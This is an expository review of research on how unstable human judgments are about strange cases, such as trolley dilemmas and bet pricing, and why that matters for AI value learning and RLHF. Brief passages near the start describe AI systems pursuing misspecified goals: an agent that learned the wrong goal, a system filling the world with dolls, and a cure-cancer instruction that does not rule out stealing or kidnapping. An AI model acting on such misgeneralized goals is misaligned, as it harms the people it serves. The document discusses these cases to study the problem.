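# Instability of Human Judgments About Unfamiliar and Far-Fetched Cases

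## Why a learning system asks people about strange cases

When people judge an unfamiliar case, they often make up an answer on the spot. The answer can depend on the wording of the question, the cases that came just before it, or the day. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied such answers since the 1960s, and philosophers have argued about how much weight they deserve. Unstable answers have also become a practical problem in artificial intelligence, because some AI systems learn what people want by asking them, and a strange case is often the most informative thing to ask about.

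A train makes a simple example. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, imagined a system that learns from a person's verdicts which way to send a train when people are standing on the tracks. In every situation so far, either one of the tracks was empty or the track ahead held fewer people than the other one. Two rules fit all of the person's verdicts. One is to harm as few people as possible. The other is to switch tracks only when the other track is empty, so that the driver never steers into anyone. Write a for the number of people on the track ahead and b for the number on the other track. Under the fewest-harmed rule the driver switches when a > b, and under the never-steer rule when a > 0 and b = 0. The rules part ways exactly when a > b > 0, and the data contain no such case. With some illustrative numbers:

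| People ahead (a) | People on the other track (b) | Fewest harmed | Never steer into anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | switch | switch |
| 0 | 2 | stay | stay |
| 1 | 4 | stay | stay |
| 5 | 1 | switch | stay |

The last line is the trolley problem, a dilemma the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. No number of additional ordinary examples would help, because both rules predict their labels equally well. So the system constructs a case where the rules disagree and asks the person to judge it.

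Asking people about strange cases is a form of value learning, which means inferring what people want or approve of from their answers or behaviour so that an AI system can act on it. The alternative is to write the goal down in advance, but *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives reasons to doubt that anyone can. The instruction "cure cancer" doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects, and a list of prohibitions covers only what its writers thought of. Nobody can write a formal definition of a cat in a video, but engineers can train a program to recognise cats from labelled examples. Soares suggests that a system could learn goals in a similar way.

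Developers of today's language models use a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how they start with a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences between possible responses, train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. Some developers also train on written principles, but people can interpret the same principle in several ways, a problem that *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses.

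In active learning, the learner chooses the questions it expects to be most informative, and these tend to be strange. A case on which all the candidate rules agree gives no evidence about which of them is right, so the learner asks instead about edge cases, where rules that agree about ordinary cases give different verdicts.

Edge cases rarely come up for people, but a powerful system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome may well produce them. Soares gave an example in which the training data consists of happy people, with high ratings, and people in pointless suffering, with low ones. The simplest rule that fits this data may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. The easiest way to satisfy that rule is to build a great many animatronic dolls, which no one had thought to label.

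A wrong rule doesn't show up in training either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training the coin was at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), it can happen whenever the training environment is consistent with more than one goal.

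### Keeping several rules until a person decides

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed that a system should detect when its training data leave the right answer open, and query a human only in those cases. They called this problem inductive ambiguity identification, a term from an earlier agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They illustrated it with an old fable of the field, in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. The photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to sort pictures by brightness. A better system would detect that its training data include no Soviet tanks under cloud, and would ask a human about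 such cases.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes this from finding the exact boundary of a rule. A learner that has already settled on brightness as the rule could show a person any number of moderately bright pictures and learn exactly how bright a picture must be, without ever testing whether brightness matters.

The most exact model of the desired behaviour is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, from a 2008 paper by Li, Littman and Walsh. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, describes it as a game. The learner starts with a set H of candidate rules, one of which is true. Each rule assigns a probability to a case, such as the probability that a person would call it acceptable. When a new case arrives, the learner compares the probabilities given by all the rules that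 have done well so far. If these are within a tolerance ε of each other, the learner answers, and it loses the game if the answer is off by more than ε. If they differ by more than ε, it outputs the symbol ⊥, for "ambiguous", and a person supplies a label, which counts against some of the rules. When H is a small finite set or a simple linear family, a learner can win with high probability while asking for only a limited number of labels, but this guarantee does not hold if the true rule is missing from H.

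Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, devised a way to get several candidate rules out of one neural network. In their running example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can succeed by using either the animal or the background. They give the network several output heads and train every head to label these pictures correctly, while pushing the heads' predictions on a separate set of unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could disagree with another everywhere by reversing its outputs while relying on the same features. The method then ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads differ and asks a person to label the top few. A label for a cow in the desert, for example, shows whether the classifier should use the animal or the background. Daniels,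 Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, changed the training to encourage confident disagreement only on the inputs where the heads already differ most.

Lee and colleagues pick their questions from existing pictures. Reddy and colleagues let the system invent them. Their method searches for a hypothetical sequence of events τ that maximizes

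J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a label for τ would be (in one version, how much several reward models disagree about it) and p(τ) is the likelihood of τ under a model of how the environment ordinarily behaves. The constant λ works as a dial for strangeness. At a high setting the questions stay close to ordinary events and may teach the system little. At zero, Reddy and colleagues warn, the person who has to answer may find them incomprehensible.

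### The answer that is supposed to be there already

All of these methods send the doubtful case to a person and treat the reply as the missing fact. Reddy and colleagues state this premise explicitly: "The user knows the rewards and unsafe states". They tested their method on simulated users, which are built to have an answer to every question. KWIK's mathematical model makes the same assumption. It treats the person's label as a coin flip, so the label may vary from one occasion to the next, but the coin's bias, h\*(x), depends only on the case x, not on how the question is phrased or which case came before it.

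Asking a person about a strange case assumes that the person already has an answer. This is true of the cow in the desert, where the data were ambiguous but the person was never in doubt. When there are five people on one track and one on the other, the person may not have a settled answer either.

*Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on measuring people's values, called it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable things are, and that careful questioning can bring these out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues find the same premise in RLHF, where developers assume that each rater has a preference and that the rating task captures it. They accept that this holds well enough when one response is clearly better than another, but doubt that it holds for value-laden, abstract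 or unfamiliar questions, which developers increasingly ask. Some of the people who first proposed asking people about strange cases also had some sense of the problem. Soares wondered how a system could learn from operators with poor introspective access to their own goals, and Taylor and colleagues remarked in passing that humans may find "weird" examples difficult to judge correctly.

Psychologists distinguish looked-up judgments, which report a view the person settled earlier, from constructed judgments, which the person forms on hearing the question. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, compare someone's attitude to a person they know with their attitude to a new workplace policy on weekend community service. They have direct experience of the person and plenty of information, most of it favourable, but no experience of the policy and only a few mixed considerations about it. Some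 researchers have held that people construct every attitude each time they need it. According to Tormala and Rucker, the more common position is that people store and retrieve some attitudes and may construct others when needed.

An answer that people construct on the spot can still be stable. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 works out the answer each time and always gets 408. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, describe people as deriving specific preferences from more basic values, and if both the values and the derivation stayed fixed, the preferences would too. The derivation can vary because people have to look for cues as they go, and some of those cues may lie in the question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that when people form a preference while dealing with a system, that system becomes part of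 the process that generates its own training signal.

There is also the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no view but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Because the person has not weighed anything, the answer carries no information about their values. Ghafouri and colleagues insist on distinguishing this from a constructed judgment, which reflects at least some of the considerations the person cares about, though they admit that the two overlap.

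### How an answer can shift

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same facts in different words. For example, a railway sounds better if nine in ten of its trains are said to run on time than if one in ten is said to be late. An order effect is a change in the answer to a case caused by the cases the person judged before it. A modest flat seems roomy to someone who has just viewed a cramped one. A context effect is a change caused by anything else around the question, such as the setting or the other options on show. A mid-priced bottle of wine looks reasonable once the shop puts a very expensive one beside it.

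These influences matter in different ways depending on the kind of error they produce. Suppose that a person's usual answer on some scale is v, and that on occasion i they answer

v + b + eᵢ

where eᵢ scatters around zero and b pushes the same way every time. The scatter is random error. A bathroom scale has it if the reading jumps about by a few hundred grams whenever the same person steps on again. The constant push b is systematic error, as on a scale whose pointer rests at two kilos when nobody is standing on it. Averaging n independent answers shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√n and leaves b exactly where it was, so a learner that merely asks more often ends up more confident of v + b. The manner of asking can cause either kind. According to *Knowing What You Want*, a question that confuses people adds random error, and one that hints at the "correct" response adds systematic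 error.

The same influence can produce either bias or noise, depending on how the cases are presented. If every respondent sees them in the same order, an order effect may shift all of their answers in one direction. Shuffling the order for each person turns much of that shift into random variation. Some variation is worth keeping, however. A person who chooses A over B in three contexts out of four may simply have a weak preference for A, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, and a learner can record it as one.

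### Unfamiliar, far-fetched, difficult, controversial

People call a case "strange" or "hard" for several reasons, and one reason can apply without the others. A case is unfamiliar if the person answering has not met it before, so choosing a mortgage can be unfamiliar to a first-time buyer but routine for a broker. A case is far-fetched if it describes a situation that no one has met and that is unlikely or impossible in ordinary life. The description can still become familiar, since a philosophy lecturer may have discussed the trolley problem hundreds of times. A far-fetched case can also be easy. Hardly anyone needs time to decide whether to press a button that would turn the Moon to dust, kill everyone on Earth and benefit nobody.

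In a difficult case, the person judging has reasons to decide either way. Many such cases are ordinary, such as whether a frail parent should leave home. A controversial case is one on which people disagree with each other, even though each of them may be quite certain, as many are about the death penalty. A learning system has good reason to treat disagreement between people differently from one person's uncertainty. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) discuss ways of preserving disagreement among the people who label data, which is often lost because standard practice keeps only the aggregated labels. Some apparent disagreements come from interpreting a word differently rather than from a clash of values. For example, two raters may differ over which response is more helpful because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

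For someone who has never heard of it, the trolley problem is unfamiliar, far-fetched, difficult and controversial all at once. An active learner is likely to select cases that combine these features because it looks for cases on which plausible rules conflict. When the rules are moral ones, the person answering may find both compelling, while other people firmly favor one or the other. The same procedure also selects the cow in the desert, which is unusual but easy for everyone to judge. If people's answers to trolley problems turn out to be unstable, then, the strangeness of the case is only one possible cause, along with its difficulty and the controversy over it.

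## Choice and pricing experiments that measure one preference in two ways

The oldest evidence that people construct their answers comes from bets, which are much less far-fetched than runaway trains. In the late 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they put on the same bets depended mostly on the amounts of money. As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), this suggested that a person might choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

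Procedure invariance requires equivalent ways of asking about options to produce the same ranking. Weighing meets this requirement, because if a pan balance tips towards one of two stones, a spring scale will also give that stone the higher reading. To test whether preferences meet it, an experimenter asks people about the same two options in two equivalent ways and counts those whose ranking flips. Such a flip, called a preference reversal, violates procedure invariance. The experimenter does not need to know which option is better to identify a violation, because neither option can be both better and worse than the other.

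### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals in the laboratory in 1971 and then repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. A typical pair of bets looked like this, with each chip worth 25 cents:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) |

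Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Each gambler first chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of the time they put a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, the figure was 87%. Knowing which bet a gambler chose was therefore almost no help in predicting which one that gambler would price higher.

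Someone with such preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a gambler prefers the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. The experimenter sells the gambler the long shot for 12 chips, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for 8. The gambler has lost 4 chips and holds no bet, so the same trades can be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that this could work on participants who stuck to their answers, and some participants did.

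In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave peculiarly. The reversals persisted even when they offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for income and order, and had economists run the study. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the participant, and still found many reversals. Two later studies eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, the participants may have learned to be consistent without discovering what they had wanted all along.

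A reversal doesn't prove by itself that procedure invariance has failed. Write S for the safe bet, L for the long shot, and c(S) and c(L) for their prices. If invariance holds, a person is indifferent between a bet and its price, and a reversal implies

c(S) ~ S ≻ L ~ c(L) > c(S)

where ~ means indifference and ≻ means preference. The chain runs in a circle, so the person could simply have circular preferences. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) separated the two explanations by adding a sum of cash, X, that lay between the two prices a person had named. They then had the person choose between X and each of the bets:

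| Long shot or X? | Safe bet or X? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | X | Circular preferences |
| X | X | Long shot overpriced |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet underpriced |
| X | Safe bet | Both |

Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In nearly two thirds, people overpriced the long shot. They asked for more than X to give up the bet, but took X when offered a choice between the two. "Overpriced" here means priced higher than their choice implies, though the choice isn't necessarily the truer answer. One likely cause is that the prize and the price are both in dollars, so a large prize carries extra weight when people name a price. The reversal rate fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money.

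Reversals also occur without gambling. When Tversky and colleagues offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, people chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time. In another experiment, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that was cheaper per life saved. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive, a procedure called matching. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When Irwin and colleagues (1993) asked about cleaner air and a better computer, 41% of respondents chose the air but put a higher price on the computer.

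Tversky and Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three possible interpretations of such results. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. This represents the view that values exist, like body temperature, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. The third says they are nothing until he calls them, which represents the view that people commonly construct their values when asked. Slovic concluded that the evidence fits the third view best, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environments.

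The casino results rule out the second view. The first is harder to reject, because people who overprice long shots may still have a real preference that the pricing task distorts. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tie the usual middle position to experience, arguing that consumers construct preferences mainly when they are new to something.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

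People whose answers are consistent may still have made them up. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed six products to 55 business students and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. The offers were real, since a random device decided whether a sale would go ahead on the basis of the first answer or the second. These are the average maximum prices for the fifth of the students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest:

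| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Although the first number (the anchor) was plainly irrelevant, students with high numbers typically offered two to three times as much as students with low numbers. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Any one student's prices would have looked reasonable on their own. The inconsistency appears only when students are compared, because one group offered more for the average wine than another did for the rare one.

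Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. For example, someone might accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her number ends in 25, and for whatever reason she agrees to pay $25 for the average wine. To be consistent, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25, and her later prices must fit her earlier answers. Her answers are consistent with each other, even though the first could easily have been different.

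To check that people weren't just unsure what the goods were like, the researchers had 132 participants listen to an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. Some then considered, hypothetically, whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. All then named the payment they would require for sounds of various lengths. The low-anchor group asked for 40 cents on average and the high-anchor group for 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and their prices did not move closer together over nine rounds. In an auction, bids converged within each trading group, but towards a level that depended on the group's anchor.

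The first number people saw continued to influence the prices they asked for later. In an experiment with three different sounds, one group saw anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and another group saw them in reverse. The group that started at 90 cents asked for more for the last sound, 63 cents on average compared with 45, even though its anchor for that sound was 10 cents and the other group's was 90. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that people sometimes don't even know whether an experience they have sampled is good or bad.

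Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022), in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, list several later experiments that found weaker effects. In another experiment they list, only plausible anchors had an effect, and others found no effect for peanuts, collectible sports cards or a bottle of wine. In their own three experiments, they varied the anchor and whether people would have to pay. Anchors made a substantial difference only when the question was hypothetical. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined earlier data with new replications and found the effect generally robust, though differences in procedure could not explain why earlier results had been so inconsistent. A meta-analysis of 53 studies of anchoring on prices, by Li and colleagues, found a moderate effect.

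The broadest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects on all kinds of numerical judgment. High anchors raised answers by about 0.8 standard deviations relative to low ones, and the effect remained large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But it shrank or disappeared when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to answer well. The social security experiment had both features, so its tripled prices look unusually strong. Anchoring itself is well established, especially where people might take the number as a hint. Preference reversals have the better record, since they persisted when economists tried to eliminate them.

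Questions about far-fetched cases, however, are bound to be hypothetical. Experimenters cannot make people live with their verdicts on a trolley problem, so they cannot use a real transaction, which was the best remedy in the pricing studies.

### Two ways of asking a moral question

Preference reversals also occur when people choose on behalf of others. Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues (2021), in *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, found them among medical and economics students making decisions for patients and clients. Experiments on moral judgment borrow two designs from this literature. One compares choosing or rating with matching. The other compares separate evaluation, in which people judge options one at a time, with joint evaluation, in which they see them side by side. In an example from consumer research, people who judged political candidates separately preferred one who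 would bring 1,000 jobs to one who would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. When they saw the two side by side, they preferred the second. It is hard to judge whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without another number to compare it with.

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants, using both designs. A poster from the same project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives average ratings for six pairs of emergencies. In one version of each, somebody kills one person indirectly, through some mechanism, to save five others, and in the other, somebody kills one person directly and brutally to save 100. People who saw only one kind of case gave the indirect killings an average moral rating of 1.32 and the direct ones 0.13. People who saw both on the same page rated the indirect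 killings 0.50 and the direct ones 0.59. The shift is statistically significant, but the second gap is so small that it is safer to say the comparison removed the difference than that it reversed it.

Matching had a larger effect. Participants had to fill in a missing number of lives so that the two killings would be equally right. If someone writes that direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as indirect killing that saves 5, they should judge direct killing that saves 100 to be better. Matching implied a preference for direct killing in 92% of cases, compared with 60% when people chose between the two. The gap also appeared among 134 students who did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, with direct killing preferred in 86% of cases by matching and 53% by choice.

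Treating these tasks as equivalent is a problem because the blank presupposes that some number of lives would be enough. A person who thinks brutal killing is wrong whatever the number can write in a billion, but has to think of doing so. Part of the gap may therefore come from people who saw no obvious way to express their view on the form.

In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) chose a topic where trade-offs are harder to refuse. They asked people which of two programmes for an invented cancer would be more ethical to fund. One saved a higher percentage of patients, and the other relieved a painful or unpleasant symptom. In the first experiments, people favoured the life-saving programme in 60% of cases when choosing or rating and in 85% when matching. In another study, people rated the life-saving programme as more ethical when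 they saw both programmes together, but rated the two about equally when they saw them one at a time.

The second study is the most revealing because 138 students answered in both ways, at least 13 days apart. For each pair, between 24% and 33% of answers reversed in the expected direction, and between 13% and 22% reversed in the opposite one. Averaged over the nine pairs, about 45% of answers changed. Given the students' overall leanings, about 51% would have changed if their answers in the two sessions had been unrelated. The matching task therefore shifted answers systematically towards saving lives, but there was also a lot of inconsistent variation, and little sign that students carried a settled view from one session to the next. Inattention may explain some of the inconsistency.

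Lemli and Landy say that their findings apply mainly to new treatments that people have not yet formed a preference about. They report a total of 500 participants, but the groups they analysed add up to 413. About half of the participants in the joint-evaluation study failed a comprehension check, though the results of that study were much the same when everyone was included.

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues, 2017) presented two trolley cases separately and together. In the first, a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from three workers onto a side track, where it kills one. In the second, a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a large man in front of the boxcar, which kills him but saves five people. When people saw only one case, 75.5% would divert the boxcar in the first and 41% would drop the man in the second. Another group saw both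 emergencies at once and had time to use only one switch. In that group, 45% would drop the man, 18% would divert the boxcar and 37% would do nothing.

Diverting had gone from the clear favourite to the least popular option. When the researchers repeated the experiment and told participants that their first choice was no longer available, most of those who had wanted to do nothing switched to dropping the man. Barak-Corren and colleagues argue that comparing options side by side leads people to look for a principle they can state, such as "save the most lives" or "do no harm". The usual justification for diverting but not dropping is that one may cause a death as a foreseen side effect but not as a means, and few people think of that unprompted.

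This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the casino bets. In the combined case, diverting the boxcar means leaving five other people to die whom one could have saved, which was not true when the boxcar was the only emergency. A perfectly consistent person could therefore divert in the single case and drop in the combined one. The rise in inaction is harder to explain this way, since someone who was willing to divert could still do so. But the rise was borderline in the first experiment, and in the second it was clear only when the question was what people would do, not what they should do.

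### When the answer someone wants is not on offer

The Moral Machine is the largest survey to use far-fetched moral cases. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should kill, and collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The groups could differ in number, age, sex, fitness or social status. One result was a strong preference for sparing the young over the old.

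Visitors to the Moral Machine website could not say that a self-driving car should ignore a person's age when choosing whom to spare. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) gave people that option, most preferred that the car treat young and old equally. Most also preferred equal treatment regardless of characteristics such as sex and social status.

Some made-up numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 want equal treatment and 20 want the car to spare the young. If the survey doesn't offer equal treatment as an option, the 80 have to choose a side, and perhaps 50 of them choose "young" as a tiebreaker. The survey then shows 70% in favour of the young, although only 20% hold that view. One reason to force a choice is that a car that can't stop will hit somebody, but an engineer could still program the car to treat people equally by ignoring their ages.

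Lemli and Landy's treatment study has a smaller version of the same gap. For each pair of programmes, the analysis excluded people who rated the two as equally ethical, and people in the choice group could not report a tie. The reported percentages therefore describe only answers that favoured one programme, including those from people who had to choose.

Adding an option can also change how people choose among the others, which is called a context effect. In an attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports that such effects occur in ethical decisions and vary partly because individuals rank the features of the options differently.

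### Preferences that exist before the question

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that psychologists had taken too far the idea that people construct their preferences. In his view, much of the evidence shows only that people struggle with absolute values and trade-offs and so rely on whatever reference point is available. They may still have inherent preferences, which can stay dormant until they encounter the thing itself. Someone ordering a pillow may pick "medium" because it comes between soft and firm, but how well they sleep on it doesn't depend on which options were listed.

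Some of the pricing data support Simonson. When Ariely and colleagues asked participants to rank the unpleasant sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was off, the anchor had no detectable effect on its rank. Participants seemed to know how much they disliked the sound even though they didn't know what it was worth in dollars. The overpricing of long shots also fits his view, because he expects people to find tasks like putting a dollar figure on a bet hard.

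His account has more trouble explaining the road safety programmes and the cancer treatments, where changing the question changed which option ranked first. These reversals may not be due to matching alone, because there is also evidence that people choosing directly give extra weight to whichever attribute seems most important, perhaps because that makes the decision easier to justify. When two procedures disagree, at least one of them is not measuring a fixed ranking, but the disagreement doesn't show which one, or whether a fixed ranking existed at all. Someone could settle their preference about a pillow by using it for a few nights, but no later experience could check their answer about the man on the trapdoor.

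## Moral dilemmas in a different order or wording

Most experiments on unstable moral judgments use two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills him. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet people tend to approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

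Philosophers invented these cases to test moral principles. As Kauppinen explains in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, two cases that differ in a single respect can show whether that respect matters morally. The doctrine of double effect, which says that one may cause a death as a side effect but not as a means, fits the usual verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. Judith Thomson's Loop case counts against it. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would still kill them if hitting a large man on the loop didn't stop it. Many philosophers think the bystander may divert the trolley even here, although this saves the five only because the trolley hits the man. If the verdicts depend on which case people read first, that undermines arguments like this one.

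### How one case affects the next

In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill gave people several dilemmas in one of two orders. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came after two medical cases, in which five patients could live if a healthy person died. The order made almost no difference to the ratings of the medical cases. Petrinovich and O'Neill's statistical test did not detect this, but Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel found it when they reanalysed the data in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2011), and they saw the same pattern in other researchers' results. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants who judged Switch first found it acceptable to divert the trolley, compared with 78% of those who judged Footbridge first. For pushing the man, the figures in the two orders were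 46% and 48%.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 people at the University of Göttingen. A train is about to hit three railway workers, and an employee called Karl can save them in a way that kills one stranger. Participants judged five versions, one at a time, and could not go back to change an answer. Half began with Footbridge and worked towards Switch, and the other half went in the opposite direction. Another 100 people judged one version each, to show what the ratings looked like without any earlier case. These are the average ratings for three of the versions, where 1 means that Karl should not act at all and 6 that he absolutely should:

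| | Judged alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Footbridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

The rating for Footbridge was identical in both orders, but the rating for Switch was lower when people judged it last. Of the 25 people who judged Switch first, 17 were in favour of diverting the train, while 17 of the 25 who judged it last were against.

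Disapproval carried over to later cases much more often than approval did. Of the 20 people who began with Footbridge and objected to pushing the man, only three approved when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began with Switch and approved, 11 disapproved when they reached Footbridge. Perhaps people who condemn pushing settle on a rule against killing the innocent and then apply it to every case that follows.

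The effect was unusually large, and Wiegmann and colleagues think this was because they arranged the five versions so that each differed only slightly from the one before. Someone who has just condemned one version has little reason to judge the next differently. The exact size of the shift is uncertain, though, because only 25 people saw the versions in each order.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) had about 1,400 academics rate the same kinds of cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The rating for diverting rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad side. The rating for pushing fell from 5.5 to 5.2, so people became slightly more lenient about pushing after they had judged Switch, though it took a large sample to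 detect this. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of this research, therefore oversimplifies a little when it compares the pattern to a ratchet because people seem willing to make their later verdicts stricter but not more lenient.

Judgments about Loop also depend on order, which matters because philosophers have relied on the case to reject a principle. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) collects the results of many such experiments. In one of them, 34% of participants who had just judged Switch denied that it was permissible to divert the trolley in Loop, compared with 56% of those who had just judged Footbridge. The paper also includes an everyday case. Nick is selling a used car from a year in which many cars had a manufacturing defect, and he lies to a buyer about the year. When participants read first about a buyer who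 was a stranger and later about one who was a friend, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend. In the reverse order, 66% did.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In a 1993 study by Petrinovich and colleagues, some people read that throwing the switch would result in the death of the one person on the side track, while others read that it would result in the five people on the main track being saved. The two groups answered differently, even though the story was the same and both knew how many people would live and die. Petrinovich and O'Neill varied the wording again in 1996, and more people agreed with acting when the question mentioned saving than when it mentioned killing.

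Most research on such framing effects builds on a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both groups read about the same programmes, since saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die. In the first group, 72% preferred the programme with the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the second.

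*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combines the results of 146 experiments, which had 49,564 participants in total. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect of wording was 0.50 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, this is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% saying yes.

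That figure is almost certainly too high. Small studies in the collection tended to report large effects, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. One would expect this from publication bias or from researchers adjusting their analyses until the results became significant. McDonald and colleagues corrected for publication bias with a standard method that adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies with weak effects are as common as small studies with strong ones. Adding 93 studies reduced the effect to 0.22, or roughly 54% against 46%, but it remained clearly above zero.

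Of about 240 separate effects in the meta-analysis, 116 came from the disease problem exactly as Tversky and Kahneman wrote it, and another 91 came from versions with a different number of lives or a different catastrophe. The average therefore mainly reflects responses to one puzzle. The original problem produced a somewhat larger effect than the rest, 0.55 compared with 0.46. The evidence on trolley cases is thinner and less consistent. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, an experiment with 1,040 participants designed to fix methodological flaws in earlier studies, reports no significant difference in participants' choices.

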